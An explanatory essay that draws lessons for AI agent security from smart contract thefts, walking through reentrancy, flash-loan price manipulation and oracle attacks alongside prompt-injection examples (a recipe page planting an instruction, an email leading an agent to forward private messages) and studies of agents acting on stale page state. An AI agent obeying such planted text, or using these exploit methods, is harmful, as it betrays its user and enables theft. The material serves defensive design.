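# What smart contract exploits teach about securing AI agents

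## What are smart contracts and AI agents, and why compare them?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and runs exactly as written whenever someone calls it. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as browsers, code or wallets. Thieves have stolen large sums from smart contracts since 2016, mostly in public, where anyone can study what went wrong. Agents have had access to money and private data for a much shorter time. Comparing the two kinds of software helps agent builders judge how much of the older field's experience they can use.

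### What a smart contract is

A blockchain is a public database, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Ethereum, the blockchain where the first large thefts from smart contracts happened, adds data in batches called blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic reference to the block before it. According to *Technical intro to Ethereum*, in Ethereum's documentation, nobody can change an old block without changing every later one and getting the whole network to agree.

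People use the database by sending transactions, which are instructions signed with a private key, a secret number that controls the sender's account. A transaction sent to another person's account moves money, and one sent to a contract runs the contract's code on the inputs the sender supplied. Once the network has finalized a block, changing it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars, according to the documentation page *Transactions*. The signature proves only that somebody held the key, and the network cannot check whether the owner understood or wanted the transaction.

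Nick Szabo (1997), in *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, called the vending machine the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. A customer puts in coins and makes a selection, and the machine dispenses a snack without a shopkeeper having to agree. *Introduction to smart contracts*, also from Ethereum's documentation, implements a vending machine in about 25 lines of code. The contract starts with 100 cupcakes, anyone can buy them for at least one ether each (ether is Ethereum's currency), and only the owner can refill the stock. This teaching example has no function for taking the money out, and because a contract runs exactly as written, whatever customers paid would stay in it permanently.

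Every computer that checks the blockchain runs the same code and must reach the same result, so a contract's code, its stored records and the incoming transaction together determine what happens. Anyone can read the code, including customers deciding whether to trust it with money and attackers looking to steal that money.

Transactions on Ethereum are also atomic, meaning that either all their steps take effect or none do. According to *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralized finance, one contract can call another within the same transaction, which lets developers combine contracts. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. A protocol is one such service, including its contracts and the people who administer them.

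This arrangement makes possible an unusual kind of loan called a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same atomic transaction. *Smart contract composability* gives the example of a trader who borrows a large sum, buys a token on one exchange, sells it at a higher price on another, repays the loan with interest and keeps the difference. If the repayment fails, so does every other step, and the lender still has its money. Because atomicity protects the lender, a person with almost no money can control a large sum for the length of one transaction.

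Contracts also depend on outsiders for information. A contract cannot look up anything outside its blockchain, so if it needs an outside fact, usually a price, it relies on a source called an oracle. If the oracle supplies a wrong price, the contract will still act on it.

Developers cannot edit a contract once it is on the blockchain, though *Upgrading smart contracts* describes several ways around this. In a common one, users call a permanent front contract, which stores the address of a second contract containing the actual rules. Administrators can fix bugs by swapping in the address of a new contract, but whoever controls the address can also change the rules that govern users' deposits. Protocols often place this power in a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of keyholders sign (four out of seven, say). They may add a timelock, a forced delay between approving a change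 and carrying it out, so that users who dislike the change can leave first, but this also delays urgent repairs. Some protocols also have an emergency pause, a function that lets designated parties stop the protocol. Others put decisions to a vote, which makes possible a governance attack, in which someone gains enough voting power to pass a proposal that takes the protocol's assets. Stolen assets are mostly irrecoverable, according to *Smart contract security*.

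Much of the security work therefore happens before release. In an audit, outside specialists review the system. Developers may also write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. It often includes invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state the program can reach. For example, the cupcake machine must never sell more than it has in stock. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification. To find the remaining flaws, many protocols run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw privately.

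### What an AI agent is

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes an agent, which decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants, from a simpler program that follows a fixed script.

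An AI agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, which is one long text containing the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. From this prompt, the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or search the web. The harness runs any requested tool, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model answers the user, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

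The model can act on a file or a bank account only by writing a request, which other software carries out or rejects. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses, the harness might block any submission the user has not confirmed.

Everything the tools return is added to the text that the model reads next, and attackers can use this to plant instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a recipe from a web page, and the page's author has added a sentence telling any AI that reads it to finish with a joke about onions. If the summary ends with an onion joke, the agent has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text placed in its input that it follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The joke is harmless, but an agent that can read an inbox and send mail could make the same mistake with a stranger's email and forward private messages to that stranger.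 Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both use this email example to illustrate the danger.

Labels give the model some help in telling the two apart. Bolin explains that in Codex, each message in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. System and developer messages rank above the user's, and tool results have their own label. But the labels and the contents reach the model as one sequence of text fragments, and the model has to be trained to respect the labels. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions, because it only predicts the next fragment.

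Older systems had this problem and fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Similarly, text typed into a form could act as a database command, but programmers can now pass the text in a way that prevents this, whatever the text contains. The NCSC sees no equivalent fix for language models and thinks it very possible that there never will be one.

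### From Szabo to The DAO

Szabo coined the term "smart contract" and first wrote about it in 1994, according to *Introduction to smart contracts*. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1996) presented them as building blocks for digital markets. Ethereum went live on 30 July 2015. In June 2016 an attacker used reentrancy to take ether worth about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts. Reentrancy means calling a contract again before its first call has finished updating its records. The record of large exploits starts with this theft, so it covers one decade.

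Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, connected the theft with AI almost immediately. *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016), published on 19 June, lists the major contract bugs found by then and argues that all theft from contracts comes from a difference between implementation and intent. If everyone had intended the code to do what it did, the transfer to the attacker would have been a donation. Buterin credited AI safety researchers with the point that intent is too complicated to write down in full. They had been worrying that a machine could satisfy the literal wording of its goal in a way its makers never thought to exclude.

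### Buterin's essay of July 2016

Two weeks later, on 4 July, Buterin (2016) argued more fully in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* that researchers in cryptoeconomics (the design of blockchain systems around economic incentives) and existential risk (x-risk) were working on fundamentally the same problem. Both wanted to use a simple, inflexible system to regulate "a very complex and very smart system with unpredictable emergent properties". For AI researchers, the simple system was a written goal and the smart one was a superintelligence. A superintelligence told to cure cancer might conclude that the most reliable way was to kill everybody first. On a blockchain, the simple system was a fixed algorithm, and the smart ones were the people with money at stake who would look for ways around it. By Buterin's analogy, AI safety has agents with an IQ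 of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics has agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

The essay's practical advice has aged well. Buterin recommended rules that deliberately slow actions down. He pointed out that the proposed rescue of The DAO's money was possible only because the fund's rules imposed long delays. He also described curators with enough power to stop an attack but too little to carry out a serious one themselves, and compared this to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Formal verification could give partial guarantees, such as that a certain action can never happen in less than seven days. Buterin ranked redundancy as the most important lesson, with different teams building different pieces so that one team's oversight is not repeated in all of them.

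Buterin makes the comparison cautiously. He calls the two problems "certainly different", describes the known remedies as partial, and says that no one can prove "honesty" in general because no one can fully define it.

The essay has other limits that are easier to see now. It predates language-model agents, and its AI pursues a goal written as a formula. Today's agents have no such formula because their behaviour comes from training. Developers can also retrain the model or change its instructions, so "inflexible" describes a contract much better than it describes the controls on an AI. The essay also doesn't cover strangers slipping instructions to the AI.

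The parts of a smart contract system and an AI agent can reasonably be matched in two ways. In Buterin's scheme, the contract is the simple controller, surrounded by clever people. Its counterpart in an agent would be the harness, with its permissions and approval rules, and the model would be one of the clever parties that the rules have to contain. To a thief, though, an agent with a wallet looks like the contract itself, since it holds the assets and takes input from strangers. A flaw in a contract's code may well teach something about writing permission rules for agents, but it is much less obvious that it teaches anything about the model.

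### Why the comparison might hold, and why it might not

Smart contracts and AI agents are worth comparing because both exercise real authority without a person approving each action. A contract pays out deposits automatically, and an agent with authority over its user's files and accounts may take dozens of steps between human checks. Both also have to handle input from people who would like to misuse that authority.

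Irreversible harm is the weakest of the parallels, because it depends on the agent's tools. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts an ordinary web request, such as a weather lookup, where a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, with a blockchain transaction, where a mistake can cause permanent financial loss. Many agent actions are closer to the weather lookup, but sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file can't be undone. An agent that can sign blockchain transactions can cause the same irreversible harm as a smart contract. Giving agents this access is no longer a rare idea, as the survey found 317 relevant works on connecting agents to blockchains.

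The comparison may fail because smart contracts are built differently from the language models that run AI agents. A contract on Ethereum can be at most 24 kilobytes. Large protocols get around this limit by splitting their code across several contracts, so they can be complex, but people wrote every rule and the rules give the same result each time. A caller can choose among a contract's functions and supply values, but in an ordinary contract no value can add a new function. A language model accepts any text. Its output can differ between runs on identical input, as Algithami notes, because the software picks each fragment partly at random. Even without the randomness, a model would still consist of learned numbers instead of rules that somebody wrote, and nobody could list in advance which texts should lead to which actions.

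That objection applies less to the rest of the agent. The Frontier Model Forum says the model and the harness can fail in ways that are hard to predict, but it considers the execution environment and tool access well suited to conventional controls that work the same way every time. Those controls also determine how much damage a successful injection can do. An agent with only a few narrow permissions may do little harm under an attack that would let a less restricted agent leak its user's data.

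## How did reentrancy empty The DAO?

In June 2016 an attacker was able to take about a third of the ether in The DAO because its code paid investors before reducing their recorded balances. An investor who asked again during the payment could collect the same balance again.

### A small ledger

Suppose a contract holds 100 ether for its customers, including 10 for one customer. Its withdrawal function checks the customer's balance, sends the money and then sets the balance to zero. This order is unsafe even though a contract does only one thing at a time. A customer on Ethereum can also be a contract, and sending ether to a contract runs that contract's code. The paying contract waits mid-function until that code finishes. If the customer's code requests another withdrawal during this wait, the function starts again from the top while the customer's balance is still 10.

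| Event | Ether in the contract | Customer's recorded balance | Ether the customer has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| First request: the contract pays | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Second request, during the first payment | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Third request, during the second payment | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| All three calls finish and zero the balance | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The customer owned 10 ether but withdrew 30. If the contract had set the balance to zero before paying, there would have been nothing left to withdraw on the second request.

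### The theft

The DAO began selling tokens on 30 April 2016 and took in 11.5 million ether, then worth about $150 million. Token holders would vote on which projects the fund backed. Investors who wanted to leave had to split off into a "child DAO", a new fund running the same code, and take their share of the ether with them.

*Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) reconstructs the theft from the code and public transaction records. The split function calculated the investor's share from their token balance and moved that much ether to the child fund. It then paid out any reward the investor was owed, and finally set the balance to zero. The rewards were tiny, but paying one to a contract ran that contract's code. The attacker's code called the split function again before the balance was set to zero, so The DAO moved the same share again.

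Ethereum limited how deeply such calls could nest, and the last lines of the function would eventually zero the attacker's balance. Daian estimated that this should have capped the gain at about 30 times the attacker's real share. But the tokens were transferable, and the attacker moved them to a second account before the last lines ran. The function therefore zeroed an account that was already empty, and the attacker could use the same tokens to repeat the attack.

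Reentrancy was a known flaw before the attack. An audit of Ethereum's underlying machinery had identified it as a danger to applications, according to *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, a post published on the research blog Hacking Distributed on the day of the theft. A developer wrote about it publicly on 9 June. On 12 June one of The DAO's leaders said that its money was safe, and by 14 June a fix was awaiting token holders' approval. The attacker struck on 17 June. By then, the split proposal used for the theft had been public for the required week under the title "Lonely, so Lonely".

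The repair would have failed anyway. It changed the reward function to record each reward before sending it. On a second pass, no reward was owed, but the function still sent a payment of zero, which was enough to run the recipient's code. That code could call the split function, which still updated its balances last. Daian points out that in the repaired version, each function was harmless without the other. Reviewers tend to read functions one at a time and assume that a call to a safe function is safe, which is probably why so many missed the combination.

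### How much did the attacker take?

Published dollar figures run from $40 million to $150 million, but the $150 million at the top of Daian's post is roughly what the whole fund was worth. Hacking Distributed counted more than 2 million ether, or $40 million, soon after the theft. The accepted figure is now 3.6 million ether, usually given as $50 million. The dollar figure rose less than the ether count because the price of ether was falling. The early estimate implies a price of nearly $20 per ether and the later one about $14. At the earlier price, the full theft would have been worth about $70 million.

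### The fork

The attacker could not spend the money at once, because no one could take ether out of a child fund during its 27-day creation period. This gave the community time to respond. Honest investors who moved their money into their own child funds would have faced the same wait. Those funds would also have had the same flaw, so the attacker could have followed them in and robbed them there.

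The proposed remedy was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that would move The DAO's ether to an address where its original owners could reclaim it. The fork would work only if the people running the network adopted the new software.

Opponents said that code should be final. Hacking Distributed took this argument seriously, asking how smart contracts would be any better than paper ones if people could reverse them. The post also doubted that the event counted as a hack, because The DAO had no specification beyond its code, which the attacker had understood better than the developers had. Supporters answered that a system which let a thief keep the money would lose its users' trust, and that an extreme case justified an exception. The two sides disagreed about whether investors had agreed to the code as written or to the fund that everybody, including the developers, thought it described.

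A vote in mid-July went 87% in favour of the fork, but holders of only about 5.5% of all ether took part, and a single address supplied a quarter of the yes votes. The fork took effect on 20 July 2016. Some people kept running the old software, and their version survives as a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

### Two defences

Programmers now have two standard protections against reentrancy. The team behind Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts, explains both in its post-mortem of a later theft.

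One defense against reentrancy is a rule called checks-effects-interactions. A function should first check that the request is allowed, then update its records, and only then call anything outside itself. Anyone who re-enters the contract during that call finds records that are already correct. The rule has to cover every record. The DAO's attempted repair failed because it updated one before the call and left another until afterward.

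Some functions cannot follow the rule because what they record depends on the result of an outside call. These functions need a lock. The function sets a flag when it starts, clears it when it finishes, and fails if called while the flag is set. In the ledger above, the second request would fail because the flag would still be set, whatever the balance was.

### Why it keeps happening

Both defences are old and easy to add, but reentrancy still causes large losses. In the biggest recent cases, the developers knew about the problem and had a lock, but it did not cover what they thought it did.

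Vyper's lock is part of the language. Programmers can give it a name, and functions that use the same name are supposed to share one lock, so that only one of them can run at a time. In 2021 the team was rewriting the compiler, which turns source code into the instructions that the blockchain runs. One release stored locks in the same place as ordinary data. The fix for that bug accidentally removed the few lines that made functions with the same lock name share a lock. Each function now had its own, so an attacker could call one while another was still running. The compiler's tests did not cover this case.

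Vyper's developers fixed the fault four months later. They first described it as wasted storage space, and although they added the missing test, they did not realize what the fault meant for contracts already holding money. Nobody warned the affected protocols, and installing a newer compiler does not fix a contract that is already on the blockchain.

On 30 July 2023 attackers robbed several pools on Curve, an exchange whose contracts sent out ether before updating their records and relied on the lock to make this safe. In the source code, each function had a lock with the same name. In OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline*, investigators found the fault by examining the compiled instructions, where the functions for adding and removing money checked two different flags. In the security company Halborn's *Explained* series, Behnke (2023) estimates that about $70 million left the affected projects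 and that friendly hackers reduced the final loss to about $52 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) used the lower figure in *Fortune* the day after the theft.

GMX, a platform for leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices, lost about $42 million on 9 July 2025 even though its locks worked as designed. BlockSec's *#4 GMX Incident* (2026) explains that the lock on the contract handling orders protected only that contract. When that contract paid out ether, the attacker's code called a different contract, the vault that held everyone's assets. The vault accepted trades only while an order was in progress, and the payout happened during an order. The vault had its own lock, but a trace by Ackee, another security firm, shows that the vault had already released that lock after finishing its part of the order.

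Going straight to the vault skipped a step that kept a shared record up to date. The record was the average price at which customers had opened short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. GMX used it to value the pool. For short positions of total size *S*, market price *P* and recorded average *A*, the pool's paper gain was

*S* × (*P* − *A*) / *A*.

According to BlockBeats' *GMX Releases $40 Million Vulnerability Exploitation Event Recap*, which relays the platform's own report, the attacker drove *A* for bitcoin down from about $109,506 to $1,914. If the market price was still near $109,506, the formula then credited the pool with about $56 for every dollar of short positions, when the true figure was close to zero. The price of a share in the pool rose from $1.45 to above $27, and the attacker redeemed shares bought at the normal price. The whole operation took less than 14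 minutes, by BlockSec's timings. The attacker later returned the assets in exchange for a 10% bounty.

The 2026 theft from Solv, a service for earning returns on bitcoin, was smaller and simpler. Halborn describes a vault that issued tokens twice for each deposit of a certain kind of asset, because the transfer automatically triggered a second function that issued tokens before the original function did the same. The attacker did this 22 times and turned 135 tokens into about 567 million, which is what 22 doublings would produce. Verichains' *Solv Protocol Hack Analysis* puts the loss at about $2.7 million. OpenZeppelin, which also audits contracts, documents a lock that never worked because the code set the flag on a temporary copy of the record and left the real one unlocked.

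### Agents that act on old information

AI agents have a related weakness because the world may change between when an agent observes it and when it acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the classic form, a program checks that a file is safe, and somebody swaps the file before the program opens it by name. A contract with a reentrancy flaw also acts on an outdated balance, but the cause is that the contract itself updates the balance too late. With an agent, the delay comes from the model's thinking time. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average of 6.5 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its click across ten desktop tasks, with a range from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

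*Mind the Gap*, by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), was the first study of the problem in language-model agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, found only one other paper devoted to it. Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks by hand and judged that in 56 of them, a later step relied on something an earlier step had read. Nobody attacked the agents, so the result counts only opportunities for an attack.

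The second paper, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source browser agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was processing them. In one case, the user asks for a ticket costing no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed every test in which a price or similar fact changed or something expired, such as a login code. Three agents did handle layout changes, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code and can still find it after it moves. The others click on a position on the screen.

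These failures can happen without an attacker. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, showed an agent the same changing screen under two conditions. It succeeded 96% of the time when the chance to respond stayed open until it acted, and 29% of the time when the chance could disappear. It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary use. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 agent failures to a mismatch between the agent's picture of the screen and the real one. Some of those pictures were wrong from the start, as with a tool that always reported the same screen size, so changes over time caused fewer than 88 of the failures.

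Telling the model to be careful does very little. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page changes to one agent's instructions and found no improvement. Lilienthal and Hong had a model rewrite users' requests to discourage risky plans, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Their monitor for risky pairs of steps caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent itself produced. With all their defences combined, the share of completed runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, though the monitor's low detection rate may explain part of the difference.

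Changes to the software around the model worked much better. Jiang and colleagues added a check that recorded relevant changes to the page while the model planned its action, and cancelled the action if there were any. The agent had previously failed all 14 cases, but with the check it failed none in ten attempts at each. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds between the last look at the page and the click, compared with about 10 seconds of planning before. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of steps into single tools so that the model no longer ran between them, which cut the gap by 95%, to less than a tenth of a second.

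Cancelling after any change would often interrupt the agent needlessly, because many pages refresh their advertisements constantly. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch the screen and interrupt the agent only when a change seemed to matter. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, this raised a large agent's success from 39.5% to 44.2%, a modest gain compared with the laboratory results. Chen and Wang corrected the pending action instead of cancelling it. With a moving target, updating the click's position just before it happened raised success from 0% to 100%, although the model's response time stayed the same. Correcting the action is reasonable when a button has moved, but the agent has to decide again when a price has risen past the user's limit.

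### Which part of the ordering rule carries over

During a transaction, nothing can alter a contract's records unless the contract hands over control, so a programmer can close the gap completely by updating all the records first. Agents have no such guarantee, because a web page can change at any time, regardless of how the agent orders its steps. Rechecking the page just before acting makes a successful attack much less likely, but the page can still change between the check and the action.

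The rule does apply unchanged to records the harness keeps. If an agent may spend $500, the harness should deduct each purchase before sending the order and restore the money if the order fails. A harness that waits for the shop's confirmation before deducting could approve two purchases against the same $500, which is the mistake in The DAO's split function.

For facts that somebody else controls, the best substitute is to send the condition along with the action. For example, an agent can send an order to buy at no more than $600, which the shop refuses if the price is now $700. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers support this, because the web has no general way to check and act in one step. An agent trading through smart contracts can often do it already, since a contract can check the price and make the whole transaction fail if the condition isn't met. Locks work in fewer situations,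 because an agent's owner can lock a file or a database entry while the agent works on it, but can't lock an airline's prices.

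## How do attackers feed a contract a false price?

Most attackers buy so much of a token that its market price jumps, and the oracle accurately reports the new price. Others forge the oracle's report or take advantage of an outdated one. The contract then calculates correctly from the false price and pays out too much.

### Why a lending contract needs a price

A lending contract identifies a borrower only by an account address, so it can't check income or go to court over an unpaid loan as a bank can. It therefore requires collateral worth more than the loan, and might lend up to 75% of the collateral's value. If the collateral later loses too much value, the contract lets anyone repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. The contract needs a current price for the collateral to calculate how much it can lend and when to allow liquidation.

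Suppose a borrower deposits 50,000 tokens that trade at $1 each. The contract values them at $50,000 and lends up to $37,500. The borrower has good reason to repay, since defaulting would mean losing $50,000 in tokens to keep $37,500 in cash.

If the oracle reports a price of $4, the same tokens count as $200,000 and the contract lends $150,000. The borrower will keep the loan and abandon the tokens. Once the price returns to $1, the contract holds $50,000 of collateral against a debt of $150,000, and the people who deposited the money lose $100,000.

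More generally, if a contract lends a fraction *L* of the collateral's value and the reported price is *k* times the true one, abandoning the loan is profitable when *L* × *k* is greater than 1. If the contract lends 75%, the reported price has to be just over a third too high. Attackers must also recover the cost of moving the price, so they prefer tokens that few people trade.

### What flash loans added

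Moving a price used to require having a lot of money, but an attacker can now borrow it with a flash loan for the length of one transaction. On many blockchain exchanges, the attacker can also easily calculate how much a trade will move the price. Such an exchange holds a pool of two assets, and the price is the ratio of one amount to the other. The exchange keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so every purchase raises the price of the purchased asset by a predictable amount.

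The table shows an attack on the lending contract above. It assumes that the contract takes its price directly from a pool of dollars and tokens, and it ignores fees.

| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Price in the pool | Attacker's cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | $1 | $0 |
| Take a flash loan of $100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | $1 | $100,000 |
| Spend it all on tokens | 200,000 | 50,000 | $4 | $0 |
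| Deposit the 50,000 tokens and borrow 75% of their reported value | 200,000 | 50,000 | $4 | $150,000 |
| Repay the flash loan | 200,000 | 50,000 | $4 | $50,000 |

The lenders lose $100,000. The attacker, who started with nothing, gets $50,000 of it, and the rest goes to whoever is quick enough to sell tokens to the pool while it still pays too much.

Atomicity protects the attacker as well as the flash lender, because a failed attempt costs the attacker only the transaction fee. Nobody else can trade between the steps, so other traders can't push the price back down before the contract uses it.

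Two attacks on bZx, a protocol for lending and leveraged trading, made the method famous in February 2020. In the first, the attacker used a flash loan to place a bet that made bZx buy bitcoin tokens at about three times the market price, then sold bitcoin tokens into the inflated market. A safety check that should have blocked the trade did not run. The attacker made roughly $350,000.

The second attack, a few days later, matched the table much more closely. It used sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether and spent 900 of it buying sUSD on exchanges that bZx used for its prices, which more than doubled the reported price. The attacker spent another 3,518 ether on sUSD from a separate seller, at close to the normal price, then deposited all the sUSD, about 1.1 million tokens, and borrowed 6,796 ether, worth well over $1.1 million at the time.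 After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had 2,378 ether left, or more than $600,000.

### Mango Markets

An attacker who already has millions of dollars can create a false price without a flash loan. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform, in about half an hour. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* summarizes the court's 2025 opinion on how this worked.

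Mango had its own token, MNGO, worth about four cents. It also offered a perpetual, a contract that pays according to the token's price and has no expiry date. Eisenberg deposited about $5 million in each of two accounts and took opposite positions in the perpetual, each covering more than 400 million tokens, so one account would gain whatever the other lost.

Together, the two positions could not make money. But Mango treated the accounts separately and lent against paper gains. Each one-cent rise in MNGO added more than $4 million to the winning account. The losing account fell by the same amount, but Eisenberg could lose no more than he had put in it, and Mango's other users would have to cover the rest.

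Eisenberg then bought large amounts of MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied the oracle's price. The token's price rose more than tenfold, and he borrowed against the account that gained from the rise. When he sold his tokens, the price fell, the other account gained value, and he borrowed against that one too. He took effectively all the assets on the platform.

The oracle worked correctly, because people really were paying those prices. Four days later, Eisenberg described the episode on Twitter as a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said his trades were legal.

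### Was it fraud?

In April 2024 a jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three verdicts for two unrelated reasons.

The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because of venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case in a place connected with the crime. Eisenberg was not in New York at the time. Prosecutors pointed to a Mango user there and to a New York company that supplied technology to one of the exchanges, but the judge found these links too weak. He still found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. Because he did not acquit Eisenberg of these charges, prosecutors could bring them again in another district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department would have to decide whether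 to do so.

The judge acquitted him of wire fraud, which requires a false statement, because there was insufficient evidence of one. Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay, and it measured the collateral itself. Jonathan Schmalfeld, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024), had made the same point after the trial: "He didn't even lie to the machine."

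Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their arguments on 22 December 2025. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the dispute is largely about the word "borrow". The judge thought that labelling a button "borrow" created no duty to repay, and that Mango could have labelled it "access collateral" instead. Prosecutors answer that borrowing plainly implies repayment, and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also argue that Mango's algorithm was no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, since people controlled it and paused it in response to the attack.

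This repeats the argument over The DAO about whether users had agreed to the code or to the service everyone thought it provided. The acquittal supports the view that they had agreed to the code less than it may seem to. WilmerHale points out that Mango's code had no bearing on whether Eisenberg's purchases on the other exchanges were lawful, and those purchases were the manipulation.

### Forged, outdated and miscalculated prices

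An attacker who can forge the oracle's report can feed a contract a false price without buying anything. *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* (White, 3 December 2026) describes a theft from Hydration, a DeFi blockchain. The attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, the service that supplied the price, which led Hydration to value a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. The attacker borrowed about $2.23 million against it. Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker 10% of the money for returning the rest.

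A larger theft in July 2026 began outside the blockchain. An attacker broke into the systems that sent prices to Ostium, a trading platform, and made false price reports pass as valid. According to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026), the attacker rapidly opened and closed large positions, recording profits that did not reflect real market prices. The money came from the vault that paid traders' winnings. Traders' collateral was safe because Ostium kept it in separate contracts.

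A genuine price can also do harm if it is old. In February 2026 an attacker took money from the leveraged trading pools of Velar, an exchange running on more than one blockchain. Mezo, one of those blockchains, published a post-mortem comparing the attack there with an earlier one on Stacks. On Stacks, the oracle fetched new prices only when people were trading, and Velar's contracts lacked certain checks on a price's age. Because there was little other activity, the attacker could control when the price changed. Velar announced that this "was not a smart contract hack" and that all its contracts were safe, which is hard to accept because a contract should check a price's age.

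A false price can also come from a coding error, without any attack on the oracle that supplies it. Moonwell, a lending protocol, installed an oracle that reported a token called cbETH at $1.12 when it was worth about $2,200. The token's price was 1.12 ether, and the code didn't convert ether to dollars. Borrowers who had deposited cbETH appeared to have almost no collateral, and automated traders liquidated them within the same block. According to Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief*, the code had passed an AI review, a human review and a vote with 99% in favour.

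### What the defences cost

Protocols can make a false price harder to produce or limit its effects, but each defence has drawbacks, usually for honest users.

A contract can take the median price from several sources, so that one wrong source has no effect. With three sources, an attacker has to move the price on two. Mango's oracle used three exchanges, and Eisenberg bought on all of them. More sources help only if the price on each would be expensive to move, and a new or obscure token may not have even one such market. A protocol that requires good sources has to refuse these tokens. It also has to pay for and monitor more suppliers.

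Time-averaged prices work very well against flash loans. Suppose the contract above used the average price over the last 30 minutes, and the attacker pushed the pool's price from $1 to $4 for a full 12-second Ethereum block. The average would rise only to $1.02. To raise it to $1.33, where abandoning the loan becomes profitable, the attacker would have to hold the price at $4 for 200 seconds. A flash loan can't last that long, and other traders would meanwhile be selling tokens to the pool at four times their value. Averaging is weaker against someone like Eisenberg, who was spending his own money and had half an hour.

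But the average is wrong whenever the true price moves quickly. If the token's true price fell from $1 to 50 cents, the average ten minutes later would still be about 83 cents. A contract that lends 75% of the average would then lend 62 cents against a token worth 50 cents, which is the kind of loan the average was supposed to prevent.

A contract can reject any price outside a set range, or any sudden large change. Comparing Moonwell's new price with the previous one would have exposed the mistake immediately, and a limit on sudden changes would probably have stopped the Hydration attack. But real prices sometimes exceed such limits. In May 2022 the token LUNA lost nearly all its value in a few days, and a widely used price feed stopped at about 10 cents while the market kept falling. The lending protocol Venus kept accepting LUNA at that price and lost about $11 million. Freezing all loans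 when a price hits the limit would avoid this, but it would also prevent borrowers from acting during a crash, when they most need to.

Refusing prices older than, say, a minute would address the weakness in Velar's contracts, but the protocol would then stop working whenever the oracle failed.

**Borrowing caps.** A cap limits how much the contract will lend in total against one kind of collateral. If Mango had lent no more than $5 million against positions in MNGO, it could have lost no more than that on them, whatever the price did. A cap is the only one of these measures that works even when the others fail, because it doesn't depend on knowing the true price. But the contract has to turn away honest borrowers once it reaches the limit, and depositors earn less interest.

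Correcting an oracle can also be slow. Moonwell had a five-day timelock on changes, and Rekt News reports that this kept it from responding in time.

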